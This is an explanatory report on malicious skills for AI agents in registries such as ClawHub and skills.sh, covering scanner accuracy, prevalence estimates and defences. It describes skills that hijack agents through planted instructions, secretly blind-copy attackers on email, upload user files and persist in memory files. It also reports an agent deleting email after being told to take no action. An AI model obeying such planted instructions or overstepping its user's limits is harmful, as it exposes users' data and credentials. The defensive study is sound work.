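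Sandboxes seem to work best for following up suspicions that come from reading a skill's files. The two studies that used them seem to disagree about their value, but their methods differed. Truong-Le and colleagues found the sandbox record the most useful evidence in their tests, but their model also read the skill, and their sandbox recorded dangerous requests that the agent declined to carry out. When Li and colleagues relied on runs alone, they caught just 8% of the harmful skills in SkillTrustBench and 4% in MalSkillBench. They counted a skill as caught only if the harm happened, and ordinary tasks seldom trigger it, so a tester usually has to read the files to know what to test.

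All these figures could be worse on skills from unfamiliar sources. Wang and colleagues trained a simple detector on the words in skills. It wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless new skills from the sources it had trained on, and 62.4% of harmless skills from sources it hadn't seen. It had apparently learned what harmless skills looked like in particular collections.

Truong-Le and colleagues developed and tested their method on skills from the same sources, so their result may not carry over fully to a new registry. They also didn't check 200 of the 300 skills counted as harmless themselves, so a few of the alarms counted as false might be correct.

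### What the error rates mean for a whole registry

More than half of the skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test were malicious, whereas nearly all skills in a registry are harmless. A scanner with the same error rates will therefore produce far more false alarms in a registry for every malicious skill it finds.

If one in 300 skills is malicious, a set of 100,000 would contain about 333 malicious skills and 99,667 harmless ones. At the rates Truong-Le and colleagues measured, Cisco's scanner would catch about 300 of the malicious skills (91%) but also flag about 54,800 of the harmless ones (55%). About one in 180 flagged skills would be malicious.

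The share of flagged skills that are malicious is called precision. The table gives it for four sets of measured error rates.

| Scanner and source of its error rates | Skills flagged | Malicious skills among them | Precision | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, Truong-Le and colleagues | about 55,000 | about 300 | 0.55% | about 30 |
| Combined method, Truong-Le and colleagues | about 8,600 | about 283 | 3.3% | about 50 |
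| Cisco, Wang and colleagues | about 1,100 | about 8 | 0.75% | about 325 |
| SkillSentry on SkillTrustBench, Li and colleagues | about 4,500 | about 320 | 7.2% | about 13 |

The combined method had a precision of 93% in its own test and would have 3.3% here, with the same error rates. It still finds six times as many malicious skills per flag as Cisco's scanner. At ten minutes a skill, one person would need about five years to review Cisco's flags and less than a year to review the combined method's.

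The combined method wrongly flagged one harmless skill in 12. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 350.

These numbers assume that malicious skills are as common as in ESET's counts (3,000 of 900,000), which are one company's verdicts on a set of skills it didn't describe. If 1% were malicious, precision would be roughly three times as high in every row. The numbers also assume that the scanners would make errors in a registry at the same rate as in the tests, which were small. With only 60 harmless skills, five false alarms are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 4% to 18%, so the combined method might flag anywhere from 4,000 to 18,000 skills.

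ClawHub can block flagged skills when the evidence is strong, such as known malware, and attach a warning to the rest. But warnings become less effective when there are too many, and ClawScan had rated more than a third of the registry suspicious. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from their security tools.

### Why a pass goes out of date

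Even a perfect scanner can only check files as they are when it receives them. The Paperclip clones were harmless when they appeared on skills.sh, and the attacker made them malicious six days later, so a scanner that passed them on the first day would have been right. According to TechRadar, Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages, which contain nothing for a scanner to detect. Somebody had reserved their names, apparently for future attacks.

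Daily rescans, like those ClawHub introduced in February, shorten the time an outdated verdict can mislead people. They work best for files the registry hosts itself, and can't reliably catch a change like the one in AIR's experiment, where the skill's own files stayed the same.

TrojanPony's fake ponytail skill passed three audits on skills.sh, by Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. The published accounts don't give the dates of the audits, so the scanners may have missed the malware, or they may have examined an earlier, harmless version. If they examined an earlier version, the audits were correct but out of date. Users would see the same three passes in either case.

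Agreement among the three auditors wasn't very reassuring either, because tools that look for similar things can miss the same malware. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reports that nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so searching for them there would have found no record.

Zahn recalls in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the security company Trail of Bits had already got past the scanners skills.sh was using in June, usually in less than an hour.

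## How common malicious skills are

About one skill in 300 was malicious at the end of May 2026, by ESET's rounded counts. In March, ESET had blocked about 600 of the 60,000 skills it had scanned, or 1.0%. By May, it had blocked over 3,000 of almost 900,000, or 0.33%. The suspicious share fell faster, from about 17% to 2.8%.

Between the two dates, ESET added roughly 840,000 skills to its total and 2,400 to its malicious count. About 0.29% of the added skills were malicious, assuming ESET didn't change its verdicts on the first 60,000.

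The fivefold rise in malicious skills and the fall in their share don't show whether the danger grew or shrank. The number could have risen because ESET scanned many more skills, and the share could have fallen because ESET moved on to registries with fewer malicious ones. If the first 60,000 skills came from a registry where 1% were malicious and the rest from registries where 0.29% were, ESET would have reported the same decline even if nothing had changed on any of them. ESET doesn't say which registries it scanned in March or which it added later.

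ESET may also have become less ready to call a skill suspicious. In March it counted about 17 suspicious skills for every malicious one, and by May about eight. The drop could instead reflect a different mix of skills.

The counts are too coarse to show a trend within the period. By 19 May, ESET had already scanned nearly 800,000 skills and blocked more than 3,000, according to TechIntelPro's *ESET Invests €40M in AI Cybersecurity Innovation* (2026). At the average rate, the next 100,000 skills would have added about 330 malicious ones, and a total of "over 3,000" would still have been correct.

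### Shares from 0.16% to 46.8%

Other counts vary far more than ESET's own. Three come from studies of large or carefully chosen collections. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, scanned skills from seven registries and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. (A different Wang and colleagues tested scanners in *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH*.) *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills with static rules. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 moderately popular skills, leaving out the most popular and the unused.

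| Source | Date (2026) | Skills covered | What counts | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's scanners, in Holzbauer and colleagues | March | ClawHub | Flagged | Automated | 46.8% |
| ClawHub's verdicts, in Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 on ClawHub | "Suspicious" | Automated review | 37.8% |
| skills.sh's scanners, in Holzbauer and colleagues | March | skills.sh | Flagged | Automated | 23% |
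| Koi | Early February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious | Bot audit, findings validated by a researcher | 11.9% |
| Koi | 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious | Continued scanning | 7.7% |
| SkillsDirectory's scanner, in Holzbauer and colleagues | March | SkillsDirectory | Flagged | Automated rules | 6% |
| Pandey and colleagues | July to August | 6,309 on SkillsMP and ClawHub | Threat score above a threshold | Language model and sandbox | About 5% |
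| *SkillsMetric* | Not given | 138,133 | Risk score above a threshold | Static rules, SKILL.md only | 1.75% |
| ESET | May | Almost 900,000, registries not named | Blocked as malicious | Automated sorting and further analysis | 0.33% |
| ClawHub's verdicts, in Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 on ClawHub | "Malicious" (206 skills) | Automated review | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, *MALSKILLS* | About March | 150,108 from seven registries | Malicious (400 skills) | Scanner, then review by hand | 0.27% |
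| Liu and colleagues | January | 98,380 on SkillsMP and skills.rest | Deliberate abuse (157 skills) | Static search, sandbox, then review by hand | 0.16% |

The four shares below 1% count skills that a company, a registry or a team of researchers judged malicious, while most of the higher shares count skills that received warnings.

Koi's two shares, 11.9% and 7.7%, are the exception because they are high even though Koi counted malicious skills. The first is high because of one campaign, ClawHavoc, to which Koi attributed 335 skills. Without those, Koi would have had six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, close to what the others found.

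### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues have the lowest share in the table because they wanted to see a skill misbehave before they called it malicious. In January they collected 73,193 skills from SkillsMP and 25,187 from skills.rest, another registry that indexes GitHub. They counted a skill as malicious if it did something like steal credentials, send out data without permission or override safety controls, and if the way it was written pointed to intent rather than a mistake. They narrowed the collection in three steps:

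1. They searched every skill's text and scripts for 14 patterns associated with attacks, and had a language model look for hidden or manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4%.
2. They ran each candidate in a sandbox with a 60-second limit, using varied requests and fake passwords and keys as bait. They recorded file changes, network traffic and other activity. 762 candidates set off at least one alarm.
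3. Two researchers independently read the logs and code of those 762 and compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They confirmed 157.

Four out of five skills that looked suspicious both when inspected and when run in a sandbox were not confirmed as malicious at the last step. Most of these 605 skills were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing defences.

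Of the 157 skills, 110 fetched and ran code from elsewhere, and many of these also stole credentials. Another 16 tried to take control of the agent through its instructions, and eight did both. One email skill had the agent blind-copy the attacker on messages and not mention it.

A single publisher released 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each imitated a different brand, and all 85 contained the same 26 lines of text, including a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the computer. Without this publisher, the share of malicious skills would be 0.07%.

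At least one of the 157 skills may have been a research demonstration rather than a real attack. It was called "Full Upload Injected PPTX", an odd name for an attacker to choose. It copied a legitimate skill for making presentations and added three lines that had the agent upload the user's files under the pretence of backing them up. Schmotz and colleagues used much the same trick in their test skill.

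Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. To estimate how many they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. About eight of the 413 (1.9%) were attacks that needed more than one session to work. At that rate, the 4,130 candidates would include around 80 such attacks, which would raise the share of malicious skills to 0.24%.

A much larger uncertainty comes from the 93.2% of reviewed candidates whose triggers did not go off within 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of these would have caused harm. If all of them would, the malicious share would be above 4%, which seems far too high because most of the 762 skills that did set off alarms were harmless. If one in five were malicious, as among those 762, the share would be about 1%. This is only a rough guess, and nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

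When Wang and colleagues tried to reuse the 157 skills for *MALSKILLS*, they could retrieve only 57. They ran the published version of Liu and colleagues' scanning process on those 57, and it detected six. Some attacks may have stopped working because the attackers' servers had gone offline, but the result suggests the process can miss many malicious skills.

### 400 confirmed among 150,108

Wang and colleagues' scanner, called *MALSKILLS* like their paper, looks for sensitive operations in a skill's text, code and settings, then traces how data moves between them. In a harmful version of trip-expenses, the SKILL.md might contain an instruction to gather the receipts, a settings file might contain an outside address, and a script might read that address and send files to it. Each part could be harmless on its own, but the scanner would connect them. It then uses a language model to assess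 whether the connected steps amount to an attack.

The scanner flagged 620 of 150,108 skills. Two researchers reviewed each flagged skill, with a third to settle disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious. Nearly 90% of the confirmed skills stole data. The registries had not responded to the reports when the paper came out.

The scan produced 220 false alarms, far fewer than the scanner's own test had suggested. In that test, the scanner wrongly flagged five of 100 harmless skills, which would mean about 7,500 false alarms in a collection this size. One possible reason for the gap is that Wang and colleagues used popular ClawHub skills as their harmless examples, and popular skills may do more things that look risky. The scanner also caught 92% of the malicious skills in the test, but that rate may not hold for the whole collection either. If it did, the collection would contain around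 435 malicious skills, but the scan can't confirm that.

### What project context removed, and what it could miss

Holzbauer and colleagues started instead with the registries' very high flag rates. They suspected that many flags were false alarms because scanners usually check a skill by itself. A version of trip-expenses that logs in to an accounting service may look worrying alone, but it makes sense inside the accounting company's own code repository.

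They first ran the same two scanners on skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of the skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh, and their own check with a language model flagged 38.8% and 27.3%. The registries' own rates were 46.8% and 23%, a wider gap than either scanner found, so part of that gap comes from the registries' choice of scanners rather than from the skills.

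Holzbauer and colleagues then looked at skills that Cisco's scanner had rated high or critical and that their language model had also flagged. This gave them 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository, since the same skill can appear in several repositories. They left out ClawHub's skills, which have no surrounding GitHub project, and skills stored at the top level of a repository. They drew a random sample of 3,000 from the rest and could copy the repositories for 2,887.

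A language model compared each skill with its repository's documentation and code. It assessed whether they dealt with the same subject, whether the code was similar and whether the repository looked malicious. The researchers combined these assessments with a score for the project's age, size, activity and popularity. After this, 15 of the 2,887 combinations (0.52%) remained suspicious. Checking the whole sample cost about $24.

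The 0.52% figure is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it isn't comparable to ESET's 0.33%. Applying it to all 8,153 combinations would give about 42 suspicious cases out of more than 220,000 skills collected outside ClawHub. That would be roughly 0.02%, far below every other estimate.

There are good reasons to think the check missed some malicious skills:

- To save money, the model read at most 200 lines of the SKILL.md and README files and 100 lines from each of up to three other files. Harmful code further down, or in a fourth file, would have escaped it.
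- The 15 remaining cases were skills that matched a repository which itself looked suspicious. A harmful skill slipped into a respectable project, as in AIR's experiment, would not fit that description.
- An attacker can copy an entire project, as the publisher of the Paperclip clones did, and the skill will then match its surroundings perfectly.
- Repositories that the model classed as security tools did not count as suspicious, so an attacker could benefit from that label.

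Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could build a convincing repository. They also had two people review 20 flagged repositories, of which 18 were still online. Both reviewers judged all 18 benign. This supports the view that most flags are false alarms, but the sample is small. If 15% of flagged repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

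### Abandoned repositories

The same study found skills that someone else could take over, which a count of malicious skills would not include. When a GitHub user changes their account name, someone else can sometimes register the old name and recreate the repository there. A registry that still links to the old address would then send its users to the new owner's files. GitHub blocks this only for repositories that were popular enough.

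Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven such repositories, 77 of them listed on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. They registered the old account names so that no attacker could, and reported the problem to the registries. Half of the affected skills on skills.sh had 25 downloads or fewer, though one had 2,032. The researchers had to create each account by hand, so they checked only repositories with at least five stars and may have missed others.

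Nobody had misused these 121 skills, and a scanner would have been right to pass them. But their users were at risk from whoever next registered one of the abandoned names.

### Definitions, takedowns and registries

The largest differences in the table come from what researchers count. On ClawHub, Koc and colleagues found 124 suspicious skills for every malicious one, but "suspicious" means only that someone should review the skill. They deliberately did not estimate how common malicious skills are. *SkillsMetric* reports that the skills with the highest risk scores were mostly legitimate security tools when inspected manually. Pandey and colleagues separate malicious intent from exposure, which is how much damage a skill could do with the access it uses. By their measures, about a quarter of skills had serious exposure, five times as many as had a threat verdict.

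Wang and colleagues cite the security company Snyk as having documented 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub, but that figure counts skills with any security flaw. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found flaws in 36.82% of them, or 1,467 skills, including minor flaws such as keys left in the code. In its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Snyk gives 76 skills that its researchers confirmed by hand as highly malicious. That number is too low as a total because they hadn't had time to review everything their scanner flagged.

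The rate also depends on whether skills or code repositories are counted. On skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Duplicates also affect the count. For the *MALSKILLS* test, Wang and colleagues recovered 597 reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies.

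The share of skills on ClawHub that were malicious fell from 11.9% in early February to 0.3% at the end of May, mostly because the registry grew to about 24 times its earlier size and deleted many of the 341 malicious skills that Koi first found. Even if all 341 had stayed online, they would have made up only 0.5% of the listings in May. ClawHub had also begun scanning new submissions. The two shares were measured with different methods, so the size of the fall is approximate.

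Any count made on one day also misses skills that attackers published and registries deleted before then. Koi's 7.7% would be too high if it divides every malicious skill found so far, including deleted ones, by the number of skills then on the registry. Counts also go out of date quickly. When Liu and colleagues looked again later in 2026, they saw 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

The *MALSKILLS* scan gives the best comparison of registries because one team used the same method on all seven. The shares below are slightly approximate because the registry sizes Wang and colleagues report include duplicates.

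| Registry | Skills collected | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 252 | 230 | 0.61% |
| skills.rest | 9,643 | 112 | 58 | 0.60% |
| SkillsMP | 11,064 | 58 | 35 | 0.32% |
| Smithery | 10,598 | 39 | 20 | 0.19% |
| SkillsLLM | 30,734 | 51 | 25 | 0.08% |
| SkillsDirectory | 34,092 | 97 | 25 | 0.07% |
| skills.sh | 30,789 | 11 | 7 | 0.02% |

ClawHub's share was about 27 times that of skills.sh. A difference this large means ESET's share could easily have fallen by two thirds just because ESET added different registries. Some of the gap may exist because Wang and colleagues drew on ClawHub's public archive, which keeps skills that the registry has deleted.

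Even within one registry, the count depends on the method. On skills.rest, Liu and colleagues confirmed 21 malicious skills among 25,187 in January, or 0.08%. About two months later, Wang and colleagues confirmed 58 in a much smaller selection. New attacks may explain some of the difference, but Liu and colleagues also counted a skill only if it showed malicious behavior within a minute.

A more direct way to measure the share would be to have people read a random sample of skills in full. Pandey and colleagues did this with 140 skills that their system had rated benign, and found none malicious. But statistically, a clean sample of 140 rules out only a share above about 2.1%, six times ESET's figure. Lowering that limit to 0.33% would take about 900 clean skills. Pandey and colleagues also warn that because they selected skills by popularity, their results don't give a rate for a whole registry.

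The estimates near 0.3% from ESET, ClawHub, and Wang and colleagues are surprisingly close, given that they counted different things in different sets of skills. A few large campaigns could change any of these estimates. A few malicious skills per thousand is a reasonable estimate for large collections in the first half of 2026, but the share on a particular registry could be ten times lower, or far higher during a campaign.

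### Listings, installs and victims

The chance that the next skill someone installs will be malicious depends on which skills people choose, so it may differ from Expert Insights' rate of one in 300.

If one skill in a registry of 300 is malicious, it makes up 0.33% of listings, but its share of installs can be much lower or higher. If each harmless skill has 1,000 installs, a malicious skill with ten installs accounts for about 0.003% of all installs, while one with 30,000 accounts for about 9%.

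Installs vary widely between skills. Attackers publish many skills that hardly anyone finds, but the Paperclip clones showed 1.7 million installs between them. The nearest thing to a general measure comes from Holzbauer and colleagues, who found that 16% of skills with more than 1,000 installs on skills.sh had been flagged by at least one scanner, compared with 19% of all skills there. Most flags are false alarms, however, so these figures are weak evidence of whether popular skills are less likely to be malicious.

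Install counts can be too low or too high. The command-line installer for skills.sh reports installs only if the user has left usage reporting on. Xiong and Zhang excluded ClawHub's install counts because they were too low, and they treat downloads as a sign of attention rather than use. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

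As with the Paperclip clones, even an accurate install count would not show how many victims there were, because installing a skill harms someone only if the agent or the user carries out the malicious step and it succeeds.

Registries could publish how many separate users installed each malicious skill while the harmful version was available. The companies that make agents could publish how often agents opened those skills. To measure actual losses, investigators would need reports from victims or the stolen data on attackers' servers.

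Security companies such as ESET could measure exposure directly by counting the customers' computers where they blocked a malicious skill and dividing by the number of computers with any skills installed.

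## What users, employers and registries can do

ESET advises people to look up a skill's author, compare the access the skill requests with its purpose, read reviews and run a scan before installing it. Ondrej Kubovič, a security awareness specialist at ESET, says people should treat skills as software, not as complex prompts. For families, ESET shortens the advice to three questions about who made a skill, what it requests and whether they trust it. The advice is free to follow, but ESET gives it on pages that promote its own products.

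### Checks before installing

Checking the author would have helped against the Paperclip clones, because the account that published them had no connection with Paperclip, but a quick glance might not have been enough because the attacker's organisation had nearly the same name. Following a link to the skill from the product's own website is safer. Jake Moore, a cybersecurity adviser at ESET, gave Infosecurity Magazine similar advice, warning against tools promoted through hype instead of official sources. AIR promoted its fake skill in this way, by advertising it on Instagram.

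A skill from the right author can still be malicious, because an attacker can add malware to a real developer's repositories, as in the TrojanPony campaign. ESET also cautions that an attacker may respond to users to build trust.

Moore also suggests looking out for tools that demand broad access to files or credentials for a simple task. This advice works well against fake prerequisites, because filling in an expense claim shouldn't require a separate program from an unknown website. It is harder to apply to the rest of a skill, because the format doesn't require authors to list permissions, so users often have to work out what a skill can access from its instructions and scripts.

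When a skill does come with a list of the access it needs, the skill's author wrote that list, and it can be wrong. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), guidance from a software security nonprofit, describes a skill that declares no network access while its script contacts an outside address. Comparing a skill's access with its purpose also doesn't settle cases like Credit Claw, the shopping skill, which needs access to the user's money to work.

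Reviews and popularity are the weakest of ESET's signals. Attackers have inflated stars and download counts, and OWASP reports that at the height of the ClawHavoc campaign, five of the seven most-downloaded skills on ClawHub were malware. Complaints are more useful than praise because an attacker has no reason to invent them. But the owner of a GitHub repository can delete complaints posted there, so a lack of them is little evidence that a skill is safe.

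A scan warning is a good reason not to install a skill, but users have little reason to rely on a pass, since the copy of ponytail passed three audits. OpenClaw tells ClawHub users that a pass "does not replace your own judgment". ESET recommends scanning skills with its own Checker, but *The SMB cybersecurity squeeze*, which ESET published on WeLiveSecurity in September, calls one-off checks before installation "by no means sufficient".

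ESET's list of red flags includes obfuscated code and code loaded from a web address unrelated to the author. Users should be just as careful with a skill that reads its instructions from the author's own website, because the author can change the page after the skill has passed every check.

### Limits that still work when a check has failed

Telling an agent not to do something doesn't reliably stop it. OWASP recounts how Summer Yue of Meta AI asked OpenClaw to review an email inbox without taking any action, but the agent deleted a large volume of email before someone stopped it. OWASP doesn't blame a malicious skill for the deletions. A login that could only read messages would have prevented them whatever the agent did.

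If the agent runs trip-expenses in a sandbox that contains only the files for the claim, a doctored currency converter won't find any saved passwords. OpenClaw can use a sandbox, but by default it runs its tools directly on the user's computer with full access, and OWASP says most users never set up a sandbox. Those who do will find that some tasks fail until they grant more access, and they may eventually tire of this and grant everything.

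Microsoft, which sells security software, gave stricter advice in February 2026, warning that OpenClaw "is not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation", as quoted by OWASP. Following this advice means running the agent on a separate computer or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) and copying files back and forth.

Separate accounts and keys limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. OWASP recommends giving each skill its own accounts and keys instead of letting all skills share the agent's. Someone who tried the video-rating skill that ESET blocked could create a Gemini key just for that skill, with a low spending limit if the service allows one. If the skill's author stole the key, the limit would keep the bill small, and the user could cancel the key without breaking anything else. The drawback is having more keys to create and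 keep track of.

Users can also restrict where the agent may send data. OWASP recommends a list of permitted web addresses over an on-off switch for the network. If trip-expenses could reach only the accounting service, an instruction to upload the receipts elsewhere would fail. An attacker can get around such a list by using a service that is on it. Unit 42 found a group of fake Polymarket skills that sent users' private cryptocurrency keys through the messaging service Telegram, which some people let their agents use for ordinary messages. The list also needs updating whenever a skill legitimately needs to contact a new address.

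Asking users for approval works best for rare, expensive actions such as payments. A user who sees the delivery address before paying could stop a compromised Credit Claw from sending purchases to an attacker. The address should come from the shop or the bank, not from the agent's summary, because in the attack Trend Micro described, the agent presented the malicious step as normal.

Approving every command is much more tiring. Many skills run commands constantly, so a user could start accepting requests unread. It is more bearable to let routine commands run inside a sandbox and require approval only for payments, new programs and anything that needs a password.

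### Fixed versions and monitoring

Pinning a skill to one version prevents later updates from making it harmful. In April, GitHub (2026) launched a preview of a command called gh skill, which lets users do this. The command also records where the skill came from and can detect whether its files have changed at the source. Users can pin a skill to a version label or to a commit identifier, a code tied to the exact contents of the files. The identifier is safer, because a publisher can move a label to different files unless they have turned on GitHub's optional protection for releases. ClawHub also offers pinning, according to OpenClaw's *CLI*, the manual for its command-line tool.

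Someone who pinned a Paperclip clone before 11 July would have kept the harmless copy. A pin would not have helped in AIR's experiment, where only a web page changed. It may not help with the self-modifying skill that ESET reported either. ClawHub's pin blocks updates and reinstallation, but the manual doesn't say that it prevents a skill from rewriting itself.

Pinned skills also don't receive genuine fixes, so someone has to compare versions from time to time. ESET's advice to install updates concerns the agent and its platform, so it doesn't conflict with pinning skills. Installation tools need updates as well. On 30 September, GitHub fixed a flaw in gh skill's search that could let a search result change where the installer wrote a skill's files, according to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

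Waiting a few days before accepting a new version takes less effort than reviewing it, but helps only if someone else examines it in the meantime. The harmful Paperclip clones stayed on skills.sh for weeks, so a short wait would not have protected anyone from them.

ESET, which sells software that monitors agents, also advises people to watch an agent after adding a skill and to shut it down if it does anything unusual. Monitoring is most useful against slow harm, such as a presentation skill that uploads every edited file to an unfamiliar server. It is less useful against an infostealer, which may send off passwords before anyone reads the alert. Someone also has to review the alerts, including the false ones.

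### What employers can add

Employers can set company-wide rules and track which skills their staff use. Tony Anscombe, ESET's chief security evangelist, told Expert Insights that companies should cover skills in their AI policy, vet every skill before use and teach employees about the risk. He also recommended technology that detects skills and blocks harmful ones, a type of product ESET sells.

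An AI policy is the first step, but 40% of the small and mid-size businesses in ESET's survey of 4,400 decision-makers didn't have one. Businesses that had already had a security incident were more likely to have a policy. Training only programmers would leave out many of the people at risk, such as the office workers AIR aimed its advertising at.

Expert Insights adds that most organisations can't say which skills their staff use. OWASP recommends keeping an inventory of each skill's version, digital fingerprint and date of last check. When Zenity exposed the Paperclip clones in August, a company with such an inventory could have searched it for their names instead of asking every employee, including those whose agents had installed skills from a link in a chat.

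Larger employers can run an internal registry of approved copies of skills and let agents install skills only from there. An approved copy doesn't change when the original does, and it stays available if the original disappears. However, employees have to wait for approval, and someone has to review every update. WeLiveSecurity doubts that a small IT team could review every skill once, let alone keep monitoring it. A short list of permitted skills would suit such a team better than trying to vet every skill staff request.

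### After someone finds a bad skill

ESET says to remove the skill immediately, change the passwords and other credentials that the agent could reach, review recent activity and revoke the agent's permissions. That is enough for a skill that only gave the agent bad instructions. If the skill may have installed malware, its user needs to do more:

1. **Stop the agent and disconnect the computer from the internet.** OWASP's checklist also begins with isolating the affected agent. This keeps any malware from sending out more data.
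2. **Write down the skill's name, publisher and version, then remove it.** ClawHub's uninstall command also deletes the skill from the local list of installed skills, so the details are harder to find afterwards.
3. **Treat every credential the agent could reach as stolen.** The user should change passwords and cancel keys from a different, clean device, because an infostealer could capture the new ones too. Signing out of all open sessions matters as well, since a thief with a stolen session may not need the password.
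4. **Review what happened in the accounts.** Email, shared files, payments and code repositories may show messages, purchases or changes that the user didn't make. The user should also withdraw any access that the agent still has.
5. **Look for what the skill left behind.** OWASP warns that a skill can write instructions into the files where OpenClaw keeps the agent's identity and memory, or set up a scheduled task. Both can survive after the skill is gone.
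6. **If malware ran, erase the computer and reinstall its operating system.** Snyk told people who had followed the instructions of the fake ClawHub tool to assume that their machine was compromised. Restoring the agent's old folder from a backup could bring the skill back.
7. **Report the skill to the registry.** Others may still be installing it.

Users should change the credentials without waiting for the reinstallation, because a thief can use them from another computer. It isn't always obvious whether malware ran, but if a skill asked for an extra program or a system password, there is good reason to assume it did. A company should also check whether the attacker reached other computers and how the skill got approved.

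### Takedowns and publisher identity

Until a registry removes a malicious skill, users can keep installing it from that listing. When Snyk published its findings on ClawHub in February, eight skills it had confirmed as malicious were still public. OpenClaw says ClawHub automatically hides a skill that more than three users have reported. This is fast, but four accounts working together could also hide a competitor's harmless skill until a moderator restored it.

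Action against publishers can remove many skills at once, since a few accounts published most of the known malicious ones. The June version of OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* described bans but no automatic process for them. By November, OpenClaw had added daily checks for signs of publisher abuse. A publisher who reaches a threshold in these checks can get an automatic warning with a deadline. If a scan after the deadline gives the same result, ClawHub may automatically act against the account. The warning lets honest publishers correct mistakes, but it could also give attackers more time unless ClawHub acts sooner.

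Anyone with an old enough GitHub account can still publish on ClawHub. Since June, every published skill has carried a skill card listing who published it, what it can do and where it came from. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details rather than copying the publisher's description. That should make it easier for users to check whether a skill's access fits its purpose. But users who know which account published a skill still don't know whether the person behind it is honest.

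ClawHub has a stricter rule for packages, which include plugins. According to OpenClaw, a package whose name includes an organisation's name must come from that organisation's account. A similar rule on skills.sh would have stopped the attacker from using Paperclip's exact name, but not from using the near copy the attacker chose.

On skills.sh, flagged skills no longer appear in search results or the popularity ranking, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. Someone who follows a direct link sees a warning before installing. The registry also uses an AI agent to look for manipulation of the ranking, and people confirm or dismiss its findings, according to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. It isn't clear whether this system was running in July, when the Paperclip clones were trending.

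GitHub takes less responsibility for skills installed with its command. It says it does not verify them, strongly recommends inspecting them before installation and provides a preview function.

### Signing and notice to users

OWASP wants registries to require digital signatures and installers to reject unsigned skills. A signature lets a computer check that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Koc and colleagues noted that signing on ClawHub was still a proposal at the end of May.

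By November, ClawHub had a related protection, trusted publishing, for packages but not for skills. With trusted publishing, GitHub confirms where a release comes from, and the publisher doesn't need to store a long-lived upload key. A skill publisher who automates uploads still has to store a key, and anyone who steals it could publish under the publisher's name.

Signatures would not have stopped the Paperclip clones, because the attacker could have signed them with a new key. Signatures might have exposed the files that TrojanPony's attacker added to a real developer's repositories, if the developer kept the signing key somewhere that couldn't be accessed with the stolen token. A signature also doesn't cover a web page that the skill tells the agent to read.

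People who installed a skill may never learn that it was removed. OpenClaw's moderation policy covers hidden listings and banned accounts but doesn't mention contacting users who installed a removed skill. OpenClaw's *Security* promises public disclosure of flaws in ClawHub and in software such as its installer when users need to act, for example by changing their credentials, but this promise doesn't cover every malicious skill.

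ClawHub's tool doesn't report when someone uninstalls a skill, so the registry can't tell who still has it. ClawHub could still warn users, because the tool already keeps a list of the skills installed on each computer and calculates a fingerprint of a skill's files before updating it. If ClawHub published the fingerprints of the skills it removes, the tool could compare them with the installed ones and alert the user to any match, including an identical copy published under another name.
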